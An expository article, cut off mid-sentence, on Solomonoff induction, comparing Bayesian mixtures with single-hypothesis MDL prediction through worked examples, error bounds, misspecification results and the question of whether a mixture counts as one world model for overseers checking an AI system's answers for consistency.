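# Bayesian mixtures and single world models in ideal predictors

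## Prediction by weighing many hypotheses

Solomonoff induction is a theoretical method for predicting how a sequence of observations will continue. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff developed it in the early 1960s. Its advocates think its forecasts are the ones that a reasoner with unlimited computing power and no special knowledge of the subject ought to make. The method keeps every computable explanation that fits the observations so far, weights each one, and averages their forecasts, rather than choosing one theory.

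### Sequences, hypotheses and weights

The task is sequence prediction. A predictor receives symbols one at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every symbol that could come next. The symbols can be just zeros and ones, since these can encode any other data. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, held that almost every problem of induction fits this form. For example, the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow can be stated as how a long record of sunrises continues.

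A hypothesis here is a program or probability rule that fixes how likely each possible sequence is. For example, the hypothesis "a fair coin" gives heads a probability of 1/2 at every flip, regardless of earlier flips. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) contrast this with a deck of cards in a fixed order, where one card has probability 1 at each step and which card that is depends on the cards already dealt. A much larger hypothesis might describe planets, people and the instruments that record them. It would then be a world model, an account of how things are and how they produce the observations. But only the probabilities matter for prediction, so Rathmanner and Hutter do not distinguish between hypotheses, models and environments.

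Before any data arrive, each hypothesis has a prior weight, its share of the predictor's total belief. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a person who passes an apartment block surrounded by police cars and an ambulance. A break-in, a murder or a drug bust could explain the scene, but the person does not find them all equally likely. When data arrive, the predictor uses Bayes' rule to turn prior weights into posterior weights. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the observed data, then rescales the weights to sum to 1 again.

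The mixture is the weighted average of all the hypotheses, used as one predictor. Call the hypotheses ν₁, ν₂ and so on, and their prior weights w₁, w₂ and so on. The mixture, which the literature writes as ξ (the Greek letter xi), gives a sequence x the probability

ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + … = Σᵢ wᵢνᵢ(x).

To predict the next symbol, a, divide the probability of the longer sequence by that of the shorter one: ξ(a | x) = ξ(xa) / ξ(x). Each term in the numerator is wᵢνᵢ(x) multiplied by νᵢ(a | x), the probability that hypothesis i gives to a after x. And wᵢνᵢ(x) / ξ(x) is just the posterior weight of hypothesis i, or wᵢ(x) for short. So the prediction comes out in the form that Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, use:

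ξ(a | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) νᵢ(a | x).

The forecast for the next step is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by their posterior weights. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes the same mixture as a pool of predictors whose forecasts an aggregator combines, updating the weights after every observation. Treating the mixture as a single probability rule for whole sequences gives the same forecasts as treating it as a pool of predictors with changing weights.

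### An example with three hypotheses

Suppose there are only three hypotheses about a string of bits. "All ones" has a prior weight of 1/2, while "three ones, then zeros" and "fair coin" each have 1/4. The first three bits are 1, 1, 1.

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Probability it gave to 111 | Product | Posterior weight | Chance it gives to another 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | 1/2 | 1 | 16/32 | 0.64 | 1 |
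| Three ones, then zeros | 1/4 | 1 | 8/32 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/32 | 0.04 | 1/2 |

The products add up to 25/32, the probability the mixture assigned to 111 in advance. Dividing each product by that total gives the posterior weights. The chance of another 1 is then 0.64 × 1 + 0.32 × 0 + 0.04 × 1/2 = 0.66.

To use a single theory, a predictor can pick the hypothesis with the largest product of prior weight and fit to the data, which statisticians call the maximum a posteriori (MAP) choice. Here that is "all ones", which predicts another 1 with certainty. But the data don't favor "all ones" over "three ones, then zeros". Both gave 111 a probability of 1, so the ratio between their weights is still two to one. The three bits only lowered the coin's weight relative to the other two. The MAP prediction is certain only because it ignores "three ones, then zeros", which fits the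 data just as well.

The mixture's forecasts also change in a way that no single one of these hypotheses would produce. Its probability for a 1 is 0.875 before the first bit, 0.93 before the second and 0.96 before the third. After three 1s it falls to 0.66, because the two leading hypotheses predict different fourth bits. If the fourth bit is a 1, the weight of "three ones, then zeros" drops to zero and that of "all ones" rises to 0.97. If it is a 0, the weight of "all ones" drops to zero permanently, leaving "three ones, then zeros" with 0.94 and the coin with 0.06.

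### Program length and the Solomonoff predictor

The weights in the example were arbitrary. Someone with no evidence could weight a finite list of hypotheses equally, but this fails for an infinite list because each hypothesis's share would be zero. Solomonoff instead set the weight of a hypothesis by the length of the program needed to express it.

The measure of length is Kolmogorov complexity, K. An object's K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal machine, a computer that can simulate any other. Rathmanner and Hutter compare two numbers of a thousand digits each. One is all 9s, and a one-line loop can print it. The other is random, and a program that prints it has to contain more or less the whole number. The 9s therefore have much lower complexity than the random digits, even though the two numbers are equally long.

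A hypothesis has a prior weight of about 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its probabilities, so each extra bit halves the weight. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights sum to at most 1. Li and Teng rescale them to sum to exactly 1, while Rathmanner and Hutter leave them as they are, which is one reason the 2^−K figure is approximate.

The Solomonoff predictor is the mixture over all computable hypotheses with these weights. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* points out that this mixture includes an exact copy of the reader, looking at the same string of bits and trying to guess the next one. The copy has a tiny weight because the program for a person is very long.

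A hypothesis that starts with a tiny weight can overtake one with a much larger weight by predicting better. If a hypothesis's program is ten bits longer than the fair coin's, it starts with about a thousandth of the coin's weight. If it then predicts every bit correctly and with certainty, each observation halves the coin's weight relative to its own. The two weights are equal after ten bits, and after twenty the longer program's weight is about a thousand times larger.

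Feeding a universal machine coin tosses in place of a program gives much the same predictor. A particular program of n bits turns up with probability 2^−n, so any given short program is far more likely than any given long one. The probability that the machine's output begins with x is then, up to a constant factor, the probability that the mixture gives to x. Rathmanner and Hutter find this striking because the coin tosses contain no preference for simplicity, since every program of a given length is equally likely. The mixture's forecasts can be probabilistic even though the programs are deterministic. Similarly, a person who knows that one of two doors hides a cat and the other a dog, and gives the two arrangements probabilities of 60% and 40%, has a probabilistic forecast built from two deterministic possibilities.

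### Incomputability and the choice of machine

No computer can run the Solomonoff predictor. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, trace this to the halting problem: no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. Sterkenburg adapts an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show that no computable predictor, however well designed, can eventually learn to predict every computable sequence. Given any computable predictor, one can run it and, at each step, write down a bit to which it gave a probability of one half or less. The resulting sequence is computable because this procedure computes it, but the predictor never learns to predict it.

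A computer can still approximate the mixture's probability for any given sequence from below, but it can't determine how close the approximation is. Researchers disagree about how much this helps. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*, conclude that the prediction formula can serve only as an ideal behind practical methods. Solomonoff was more optimistic, writing in a 2009 abstract in *Abstracts of Selected Publications* that incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". Sterkenburg argues against this kind of optimism, saying that any approximation a computer can run loses the one property that made the ideal attractive, which is success on every computable sequence.

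The predictor also depends on the choice of universal machine, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Suppose the machine in the earlier example had made "three ones, then zeros" easier to express than "all ones", so that their starting weights were 1/2 and 1/4. With the same hypotheses and data, the chance of another 1 after 111 would be 0.34 instead of 0.66.

The standard defense is that the choice of universal machine matters only up to a constant. One universal machine can run programs written for another through an interpreter, so an object's complexities on the two machines differ by at most the length of an interpreter. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that one can design a machine on which an arbitrarily complicated string has complexity 1, but they regard such machines as absurdly biased and the problem as a philosophical nuisance. Sterkenburg is more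 critical, because changing the machine can change the probability of any particular sequence by any factor. Ebtekar and colleagues abandon absolute simplicity and measure program length relative to a vantage point, so that programs can use all the information the reasoner already has without adding to their length. This is probably more honest, though it means there are as many Solomonoff predictors as there are vantage points.

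### Where the idea came from

Solomonoff studied physics at the University of Chicago and attended the lectures of Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who was trying to build a logic of induction. In 1956 he spent the summer at the Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. John McCarthy, one of its organizers, suggested there that every mathematical problem amounts to finding an input that makes a machine produce a desired output. By Gács and Vitányi's account, Solomonoff replied with a problem that did not seem to fit this description, that of predicting how a sequence continues from its beginning. He published his first report on the theory in 1960 and the long two-part paper in 1964.

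In his 1964 paper, Solomonoff offered four models of induction with few rigorous results, and he strongly suspected that most of the models were equivalent. Kolmogorov had independently reached the same notion of complexity, and his student Leonid Levin supplied the mathematics that later writers use. In *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*, Levin (1971) slightly widened the class of computable hypotheses to include programs that may stop producing output partway through. This helps because a program can list the wider class, whereas no program can list all the computable probability rules and nothing else. The mixture over the wider class is also a member of it. In 1978 Solomonoff proved the theorem that established the predictor's reputation, which is that its forecasts converge on the true probabilities whenever the source of the data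 is computable.

Expositions of Solomonoff's theory usually present it as reconciling Epicurus with William of Ockham. Epicurus taught that if several theories fit the observations, one should keep them all. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate the difficulty with a watch that reads one o'clock. It may be one o'clock, but it may also be three if the watch is two hours slow, or ten if a friend has set it forward as a joke. A strict follower of Epicurus would keep all these theories and so have no use for a watch. Ockham's razor, in their version, discards all but the simplest theory. Solomonoff keeps all the theories but gives simpler ones more weight. He already appealed to Ockham in his 1960 report, whereas Sterkenburg traces the appeal to Epicurus to a 1992 paper by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. Sterkenburg also doubts that the razor matters much, since the proof of convergence requires only that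 every hypothesis have a weight above zero.

### One picture of the world or many

People who oversee an AI system may have to rely on answers they cannot judge, such as a forecast about an event ten years away. They can still ask several related questions and compare the answers, much as a lawyer does when cross-examining a witness. If the system gives the event a 70 percent chance of happening and a 60 percent chance of not happening, they can tell right away that something is wrong. This method seems to assume that all the answers come from one picture of the world, so that a contradiction reveals a fault and agreement counts in the answers' favor.

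The Solomonoff predictor uses many models of the world. Even in the small example, the 0.66 combines a model in which the ones go on forever, one in which they have just ended, and one with no pattern. The weight of each depends on everything the predictor has received so far. Actual systems may work similarly. Li and Teng recount a result that a sufficiently flexible model, trained to the lowest possible prediction loss on sequences from many different sources, behaves as a Bayesian mixture over those sources. Does such a mixture amount to a single world model, and would its answers be consistent enough for an overseer who compares them?

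## What averaging gains over choosing the best hypothesis

In the example with three hypotheses, the mixture gave another 1 a probability of 0.66, while the best single hypothesis gave it a probability of 1. The fourth bit alone can't show which method is better. The argument for averaging concerns total error over a long sequence. Solomonoff's 1978 theorem puts a low upper bound on the mixture's total error. The corresponding bound for a single hypothesis is exponentially higher, and some cases come close to it.

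### Bounding the mixture's error

The theorem assumes that one of the hypotheses is true, meaning that it gives the actual probabilities of the data. We call this hypothesis μ and its prior weight w. The predictor isn't told which hypothesis is μ.

The proof starts from a property called dominance. The mixture's probability for a sequence x is a sum, and one of the terms is wμ(x). The other terms can't be negative, so for every sequence

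ξ(x) ≥ wμ(x).

The mixture may assign the data a lower probability than μ does, but never less than w times μ's probability.

The next step turns this into a statement about forecasts. A predictor's log loss at one step is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the symbol that then appeared. The loss is zero for a correct forecast made with certainty, 0.69 for a forecast of one half, and infinite if the predictor had ruled the symbol out. The step-by-step probabilities multiply to give the probability of the whole sequence, so the losses add up to −ln ξ(x) for the mixture and −ln μ(x) for the truth. The difference between the two totals is

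ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ ln(1/w).

If the true hypothesis has prior weight w = 2^−K, where K is the length of its program in bits, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most K bits.

The last step moves from log loss to the distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities. For each possible symbol, take the difference between the true probability and the mixture's, square it, and add up the squares. An inequality from information theory says that this squared error is never larger than the mixture's expected excess log loss at the same step:

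Σₐ (μ(a) − ξ(a))² ≤ Σₐ μ(a) ln(μ(a)/ξ(a)).

For example, if a 1 is certain under μ and the mixture gives it probability one half, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.69. Summed over all steps and averaged over the sequences that μ might generate, the right sides equal the expected total excess log loss, which is at most ln(1/w). So the mixture's total expected squared error is also at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence.

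A finite total over infinitely many steps means that the forecasts converge on the true probabilities, with probability 1. The bound also implies that the expected number of steps at which the mixture's forecast is off by more than ε is at most ln(1/w)/ε². If the true hypothesis takes a 1,000-bit program, ln(1/w) is about 693, so the expected number of errors larger than 0.1 is at most about 69,000 over all time. The theorem doesn't limit when these errors occur, and some may come late.

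### Three ways to predict from one hypothesis

Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, asked how much worse a predictor does if it relies on the best single hypothesis. Two-part minimum description length (MDL) chooses the hypothesis that minimizes the sum of two code lengths, one for describing the hypothesis and one for describing the data with its help. Taking logarithms turns the product of prior weight and fit into this sum, so the hypothesis with the largest product, which is the MAP choice, is also the MDL choice.

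Choosing the best hypothesis can yield a forecast of the next symbol in at least three ways. The static method finds the best hypothesis for the data so far and uses its forecast. The dynamic method extends the data with each possible next symbol, finds the best hypothesis for each extended sequence, and compares the products of each hypothesis's prior weight and the probability it assigns to that sequence. The hybrid method chooses hypotheses the same way but compares only the probabilities.

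In the earlier example, the static method follows "all ones" after 111. In the dynamic method, the best hypothesis for 1111 is "all ones", with a product of 1/2, and the best for 1110 is "three ones, then zeros", with a product of 1/4. Dividing each by the product for 111, which is 1/2, gives scores of 1 and 1/2. These add up to more than 1, so the predictor has to normalize them, which gives another 1 a probability of 2/3, very close to the mixture's 0.66. The hybrid method gives both symbols a score of 1, so it doesn't favor either.

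Poland and Hutter point out that training a neural network with a penalty against overfitting, and then predicting with that network alone, is approximately static MDL. A later section discusses whether the network itself behaves like a mixture. The hybrid method is the worst of the three. In one of Poland and Hutter's examples, two hypotheses stay exactly tied and both give each next bit a probability of one half. The static and dynamic methods correctly predict one half every time, but if the tie-break alternates between the hypotheses, the hybrid score swings between 1/4 and 1 forever.

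Poland and Hutter prove that the total expected squared error is at most 1/w + ln(1/w) for normalized dynamic MDL and 21/w for static MDL, where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. If the true hypothesis has a 20-bit program, the mixture's bound is about 14, the dynamic bound is about a million, and the static bound is about 22 million.

Their proof shows where the extra 1/w comes from. Write ϱ(x) (the Greek letter rho) for the largest product of weight and fit on the sequence x. Since ϱ(x) is at least wμ(x), the argument from dominance works as before and contributes ln(1/w). The trouble is the normalization. Different hypotheses can be best for the two continuations x0 and x1, so ϱ(x0) + ϱ(x1) can be larger than ϱ(x). Scaling the scores down to sum to 1 then adds a loss of

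ln[(ϱ(x0) + ϱ(x1))/ϱ(x)] ≤ (ϱ(x0) + ϱ(x1) − ϱ(x))/ϱ(x).

To average this over the sequences that μ generates, multiply by μ(x) and sum over all x of a given length. The ratio μ(x)/ϱ(x) is at most 1/w, so that factor comes out in front. What remains is a sum of differences in which each length's total cancels against the next. Only the sum of ϱ over the longest sequences is left, and it is at most 1 because ϱ never exceeds ξ. The normalization therefore costs at most 1/w in total. (This is the version for hypotheses whose probabilities sum to 1. Programs that may stop partway need an extra term, but the bound stays the same.)

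The mixture's bound has no normalization term, because ξ(x0) + ξ(x1) already equals ξ(x). The whole exponential difference between the two bounds arises because the factor 1/w appears only inside a logarithm in the mixture's bound, but outside the logarithm in the normalization term.

### A thousand theories of when the ones will stop

Poland and Hutter gave a simple example to show that their bound is not much larger than the errors that can actually occur. The example also appears in their earlier paper, *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* (2004). It has N hypotheses, each with weight 1/N. One predicts all ones. Each of the others predicts ones until some step i and zeros from then on, with i running from 1 to N − 1. The true sequence is all ones.

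With N = 1,024, exactly one surviving hypothesis predicts a 0 at each of the first 1,023 steps. Normalized dynamic MDL compares the best hypothesis for a 1 with the best hypothesis for a 0. Both fit the data perfectly and have weight 1/1,024, so it gives each symbol a probability of one half, even when hundreds of hypotheses predict a 1 and only one predicts a 0. The squared error is (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2 at each of these steps, for a total of 511.5.

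The mixture also counts the other hypotheses. At step t, 1,025 − t hypotheses survive with equal weights, so the mixture assigns a probability of 1/(1,025 − t) to a 0. This probability is about a thousandth at the first step and rises to one half at step 1,023, when only two hypotheses are left. The squared errors add up to 2(1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/1,024²), or about 1.29, which is well below Solomonoff's bound of ln 1,024, or about 6.93.

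Static MDL's behavior here depends on how it breaks ties, since all the surviving hypotheses have the same product. The table shows the two extremes, with log loss in bits.

| Predictor | Probability it gives to a 1 at step t | Total squared error, steps 1 to 1,023 | Total log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 1 − 1/(1,025 − t) | 1.29 | 10 |
| Normalized dynamic MDL | 1/2 | 511.5 | 1,023 |
| Static MDL, ties go to the earliest switch to zeros | 0 | 2,046 | infinite |
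| Static MDL, ties go to "all ones" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A single hypothesis can beat the mixture if it happens to be the right one. But a static predictor that is unlucky in how it breaks ties keeps moving to a hypothesis that predicts the ones will stop at the next step, and is wrong 1,023 times in a row. Slightly higher prior weights on earlier switches would have the same effect without any ties.

The gap between the methods comes from how many mistakes each can make. When hypotheses make definite predictions and a predictor follows one at a time, each mistake may refute only the hypothesis it was following. If the true hypothesis starts with weight w, as many as 1/w hypotheses can have at least that much weight, and the predictor may have to go through them all. When a mixture gives the correct symbol a probability of one half or less, at least half of the remaining weight was on hypotheses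 that the symbol refutes, so the true hypothesis's share at least doubles. A share that starts at 1/1,024 can double only ten times, so the mixture can make at most ten such mistakes.

### The case for a single hypothesis

The example is a worst case. Under Solomonoff's weights, "all ones" would start with much more weight than most of the other hypotheses, because its program doesn't have to specify a switching step. A static predictor would then do very well. Poland and Hutter conclude that MDL users should take some care in choosing the class of hypotheses and the prior weights.

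The main attraction of using a single hypothesis is that it takes less computation. In many cases nobody can compute the mixture, and Poland and Hutter (2006) add in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* that even a sophisticated approximation takes a lot of computation. The saving comes mostly from static MDL, which needs only one search for each forecast. Dynamic MDL has the better error bound, but Poland and Hutter (2005) acknowledge in *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* that it takes almost as much computation as the full mixture.

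A single hypothesis is also easier to understand. A person can read one program and trace how it arrives at a forecast, which helps anyone who has to check the reasoning. But the reader learns nothing about the competing hypotheses.

Vitányi and Li, in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, distinguish finding the true hypothesis from predicting the next symbol. In their example, a coin lands heads with probability either 1/3 or 2/3, and the evidence favors 1/3 by two to one. Someone who had to choose one hypothesis should choose 1/3, but the best forecast is the weighted average, 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, even though neither hypothesis gives the coin that bias. The average's expected squared distance from the true bias is 0.025, against 0.037 for a forecast of 1/3. Vitányi and Li also argue that the shortest description is almost always a good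 guide for both purposes, and that in practice MDL resists overfitting better than Bayesian methods do.

Choosing the best hypothesis doesn't guarantee finding the true one, even with unlimited data. Poland and Hutter give an example in which the truth is an endless run of zeros, with a prior weight of 1/8. A rival hypothesis gives a 1 at step t a probability of 2^−t, so it gives the whole infinite run of zeros a probability of about 0.29. If the rival has the other 7/8 of the weight, its weight times the probability it gives the data never falls below about 0.25. The same product for the truth stays at 1/8, so the rival is always chosen. More data doesn't change this because the rival's forecasts soon become almost perfect.

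The mixture's advantage mostly disappears in some classes of hypotheses. Poland and Hutter (2004), in *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences*, studied hypotheses that specify only a coin's bias. They first showed that the exponential gap can occur even in this class. Suppose the coin is fair and the false hypotheses give heads a probability of 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, approaching one half, all with equal weights. Each false hypothesis after the first few adds at least 1/84 to the static predictor's total squared error. With about a million hypotheses, the static predictor's total is at least 12,000, while the mixture's is at most 7.

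This is less alarming than it sounds, because distinguishing the kth false bias from a fair coin takes about 4^k flips, so nearly all of the error comes after more flips than anyone will ever observe. The expected error at each step is small, and after n flips it is roughly proportional to 1/n. Poland and Hutter call such slow decay tolerable in practice, unlike the ones-then-zeros example, where the error stays large from the start. They also prove that under mild conditions on the prior weights, the total error for a class of biased coins is comparable to the mixture's. They suspect that with Solomonoff's weights convergence is fast for many computable biases, but perhaps not for all.

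The exponential gap is real, but an ordinary problem may not show it. The mixture's advantage is greatest when many hypotheses fit the past equally well but disagree sharply about what comes next.

### When no hypothesis is true

Both error bounds assume that the truth is in the class. For the Solomonoff predictor, this means only that some computable probability rule generates the data, which Poland and Hutter consider a very weak condition. Sterkenburg is less comfortable with it because it is still an assumption about the world and hard to evaluate. He quotes the statistician Schervish, who quipped that nature, as far as he knows, doesn't suffer from the limits on computation that statisticians do.

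For practical predictors the assumption is often plainly false, because their hypothesis classes are much smaller. Statisticians call this misspecification, and it can do lasting harm. Grünwald and Langford's *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (2004) shows this with a problem in which the predictor has to label each example 0 or 1. Every example has a long list of yes-or-no features, and under each hypothesis one particular feature gives the label, apart from random errors at some fixed rate.

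Suppose one feature is good and gives the wrong label 20% of the time, while all the others, infinitely many of them, are bad and give the wrong label 35% of the time. Every bad feature is right on the 30% of examples that are easy, and is an independent coin flip on the 70% that are hard. After 1,000 examples there have been about 700 hard ones. A given bad feature has a chance of about 2^−700 of having guessed them all correctly, but among the first 2^700 or so features, one probably has. If the prior weights fall off slowly, roughly as one over the feature's place in the list, singling out this lucky feature takes about 700 bits, and it has no errors to describe. Singling out the good feature takes almost no bits, but describing which 200 or so of its labels were wrong takes about 722.

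The learner therefore picks the lucky feature. That feature is wrong on 35% of new examples and loses its perfect record, but by then another feature further down the list has matched every example so far by chance, so more data never fixes the problem. The largest gap in error rates that Grünwald and Langford's argument gives is about 16 percentage points, when the best hypothesis is wrong 20% of the time.

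Grünwald and Langford show that averaging doesn't help after a small change to the problem that makes the bad features slightly worse than chance on hard examples. The full mixture then does as badly as MDL. Nearly all of its posterior weight goes to bad features that fit the past data by chance, and their combined predictions override the good feature's. No hypothesis in the class is true, because the features jointly carry more information about the label than any one of them does.

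Grünwald and Langford argue that people use Bayesian methods all the time on classes that don't contain the truth, since they rarely know how the errors in their data arise. This is their answer to Bayesians who might object that the method was never meant for such classes. They concede that their way of turning yes-or-no classifiers into probability rules is less standard than the version for classifiers with graded outputs. But the problem is learnable, because a simple method that adds a penalty for low prior weight to each classifier's observed error rate eventually matches the best classifier.

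*Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) reports that Grünwald and van Ommen found the same failure in a more natural setting, linear regression. With finitely many submodels, MDL eventually finds the best one, but it may choose arbitrarily bad ones even with a fair amount of data. A proposed repair raises each hypothesis's likelihood to a power η. A value below 1 weakens each observation's effect on the weights. Standard Bayesian updating can't learn the right η from the data, so the repair needs a separate procedure, called the Safe Bayesian algorithm.

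### A guarantee for every sequence

The log loss step of Solomonoff's proof works even if no hypothesis in the class is true, because it uses only dominance, which holds for every hypothesis and every sequence. So whatever the data are, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis i by at most ln(1/wᵢ). This excess is called the regret. The squared-error theorem, by contrast, requires the truth to be in the class, but it then guarantees that the mixture approaches the truth.

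Sterkenburg compares this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defense of induction. Reichenbach accepted that no one could prove induction will work, but tried to show that it will work if any method does. The regret bound makes a similar idea precise for a fixed pool of predictors. The guarantee is relative, so if every hypothesis in the pool predicts badly, the mixture may too.

Choosing one hypothesis gives no such protection. Suppose the only hypotheses are "always 0" and "fair coin", with equal weights, and the first two bits are 0 and then 1. After the first bit, static MDL picks "always 0", which gives a 1 probability zero, so its log loss becomes infinite at the second bit. The mixture gives the 1 a probability of 1/6, and its total loss is three bits. That is one bit more than the fair coin's loss, which is the most the bound allows. Normalized dynamic MDL avoids infinite losses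 in the ones-then-zeros example, but its total loss is still 1,023 bits higher than the true hypothesis's.

The regret bound also applies to Grünwald and Langford's problem, where they use it to prove an upper limit on the mixture's error rate. Whenever the mixture picks the wrong label, it gave the right one a probability of at most one half, so each mistake adds at least one bit of log loss. The mixture's long-run log loss per example can't exceed that of the best hypothesis, which limits how often it can be wrong. If the best hypothesis is wrong 1% of the time, the mixture's long-run error rate is at most about 8%. If the best hypothesis is wrong 20% of the time, the limit is 72%, which is worse than guessing.

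## Whether a mixture is itself a single world model

Suppose a predictor receives only a patient's temperature readings, and two hypotheses fit them. One is that a virus multiplies until the immune system gradually suppresses it, and the other is that a bacterial infection flares up every few days. The mixture of the two gives a single probability that tomorrow's reading will be above 39 degrees. Does the mixture have one model of the illness or two?

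Whether a mixture is a single world model depends on what is being counted. If we count probability distributions over observations, every mixture has exactly one, because a weighted average of probability distributions is itself a probability distribution. All the mixture's predictions come from that distribution, however many hypotheses went into the average.

A world model could instead be the hypothesis behind the distribution, in which case the mixture has two. Or it could be the set of latents, the quantities inside a hypothesis that nobody observes directly. The virus program contains a number for the amount of virus but the bacterial program doesn't, so the mixture has no single value for it. Even if both programs had a latent for lung damage, someone would still have to work out which number in one program matches which number in the other.

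People who compare a system's answers usually hope that a single hypothesis underlies them. For example, a single account of a patient's illness would connect the answers about the fever, its cause and the right treatment. A single distribution over temperature readings gives much less assurance that those answers fit together.

### Writing a mixture as one hypothesis

A mixture can technically count as a single hypothesis. For example, a short program can compute all the forecasts of the earlier mixture of three hypotheses. That program is a computable probability rule, so it is one of the hypotheses in Solomonoff's class.

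According to *Universal Learning Theory* (2011), the mixture over most classes lies outside the class. For example, a mixture of two coins with biases of 1/3 and 2/3 isn't a coin with a fixed bias, because its forecast changes after every flip. The Solomonoff predictor, in Levin's slightly wider version, is an exception and belongs to the class it mixes over.

One can even describe the mixture as a single machine. A universal machine fed with coin tosses gives the Solomonoff predictor's probabilities up to a constant factor. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that the predictors obtained by feeding coin tosses to each universal machine are exactly the mixtures over Levin's class. Sterkenburg calls this a representation theorem because it shows that two very different descriptions pick out the same predictors.

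To see why a machine of this kind is a mixture, follow its input from left to right. The opening bits say which program to simulate, and the remaining bits supply that program's own randomness. If the code for program i is ℓᵢ bits long, coin tosses produce it with probability 2^−ℓᵢ. Let νᵢ(x) be the probability that program i, running on random bits, produces output that begins with x. The probability that the whole machine does so is

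Σᵢ 2^−ℓᵢ νᵢ(x),

which is a mixture with weights 2^−ℓᵢ. In the other direction, one starts from a mixture and designs a machine whose coin tosses select each hypothesis with the right probability. A weight of 3/8, for instance, can come from two codes for the same hypothesis, one of two bits and one of three.

In a sense, the mixture is a single account of how observations arise, in which a machine reads coin tosses and runs the program they encode. But it is a very limited world model. For a patient whose infection is either viral or bacterial, it amounts to "toss a coin, then run either the virus program or the bacterial program", which nobody would accept as a diagnosis because it doesn't identify the infection.

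We also have little reason to take the coin tosses literally. Sterkenburg (2015), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, proved that other sources of random bits give the same class of predictors, as long as the source is computable and gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. A coin that lands on 1 nine times out of ten meets both conditions. It gives six 1s in a row a probability of 53% and two 0s in a row only 1%, so a longer program can be far likelier than a shorter one. But a different universal machine can compensate for this, so the class of predictors stays the same. Sterkenburg concludes that the fair coin is only one way of presenting the definition, which weakens any defense of Ockham's razor that depends on it.

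His paper also shows that the same mixture can have many different sets of weights over the same list of hypotheses. In one of his constructions, a single hypothesis that is nearly a copy of the whole mixture carries almost all the weight that affects the forecasts, and the ordinary hypotheses get tiny shares. It therefore makes sense to ask how much of the mixture comes from one hypothesis only after fixing the weights, for example by the usual rule of 2^−K.

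### Putnam's argument

A mixture that learns to predict every computable sequence cannot itself be computable, even though the models it averages are programs that a computer can run. Putnam showed that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, constructed to go against its forecasts.

For the mixture of three hypotheses, the construction starts with a 0, because the mixture gave a 1 a probability of 0.875. That 0 refutes "all ones" and "three ones, then zeros". Only the fair coin remains, and it always gives each bit a probability of one half, so the construction can keep choosing 0s. The mixture never learns the resulting endless run of zeros, even though it is about as simple as a sequence can be. Adding "all zeros" to the list would fix this case, but there would still be another sequence that the enlarged mixture could not learn.

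The mixture over all computable hypotheses converges on every computable sequence, so it has no such gap. It is therefore not computable, and so is not one of the hypotheses it averages. Levin noted the same limit for probability rules, where no computable rule dominates all the others.

Levin's wider class avoids the problem for probabilities of whole sequences, which a computer can approximate from below, but Sterkenburg shows that the problem remains for forecasts. A forecast is the ratio of two such probabilities, and as the approximations to both rise, their ratio can rise or fall.

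His proof supposes that a computer could approximate the forecasts from below too. One could then write 1s until the approximation showed that the forecast for another 1 had passed one half, which must happen eventually because "all ones" is computable. One would then write a 0, go back to writing 1s until the forecast passed one half again, write another 0, and so on. This procedure is computable, so the predictor should learn the sequence. But just before every 0 it gives a 1 more than half the probability, which is a contradiction, so no computer can approximate the forecasts from below. A computer can at most produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right forecast, with no sign of when it has settled.

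The ideal mixture is a single distribution, but it is not computable, so nobody can run it. Any predictor that someone can build is computable, so its forecasts form a single computable probability rule, however many rules it combines internally. By that standard, a program that randomly picks one of two contradictory encyclopedias and copies it out is also a single hypothesis, so meeting the standard should give an overseer little reassurance.

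### Whether data leave only one hypothesis

A more useful test is whether evidence eventually concentrates the weight on one account of the world. Evidence does bring the predictions together. The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the main theorem in 1962, and Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, sets out its consequences for mixtures. Suppose the true rule μ has some positive weight. As the data x grow, the largest gap between the mixture's probability and the true probability, over every event A, shrinks to zero:

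sup_A |ξ(A | x) − μ(A | x)| → 0,

with probability 1 under μ. Statisticians call this merging.

Merging requires more than accurate next-symbol forecasts. Suppose the truth is an endless run of 1s, and a predictor gives a 0 a probability of 1/t at each step t from the second on. Its next-step forecasts become almost perfect. But because these small probabilities add up to infinity, the predictor still assigns probability 1 to a 0 appearing eventually. Merging rules this out, because "a 0 appears eventually" is one of the events A. Likewise, if all ravens are black, the probability the mixture gives to every future raven being black approaches 1.

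The theorem requires only that any event with positive probability under the true distribution μ also has positive probability under the mixture, which dominance guarantees. Two people who choose different universal machines will therefore come to agree on predictions, except on a set of sequences with probability zero under μ.

The weights can behave quite differently. From Leike's formula for the posterior weight, the ratio of two hypotheses' weights after data x is

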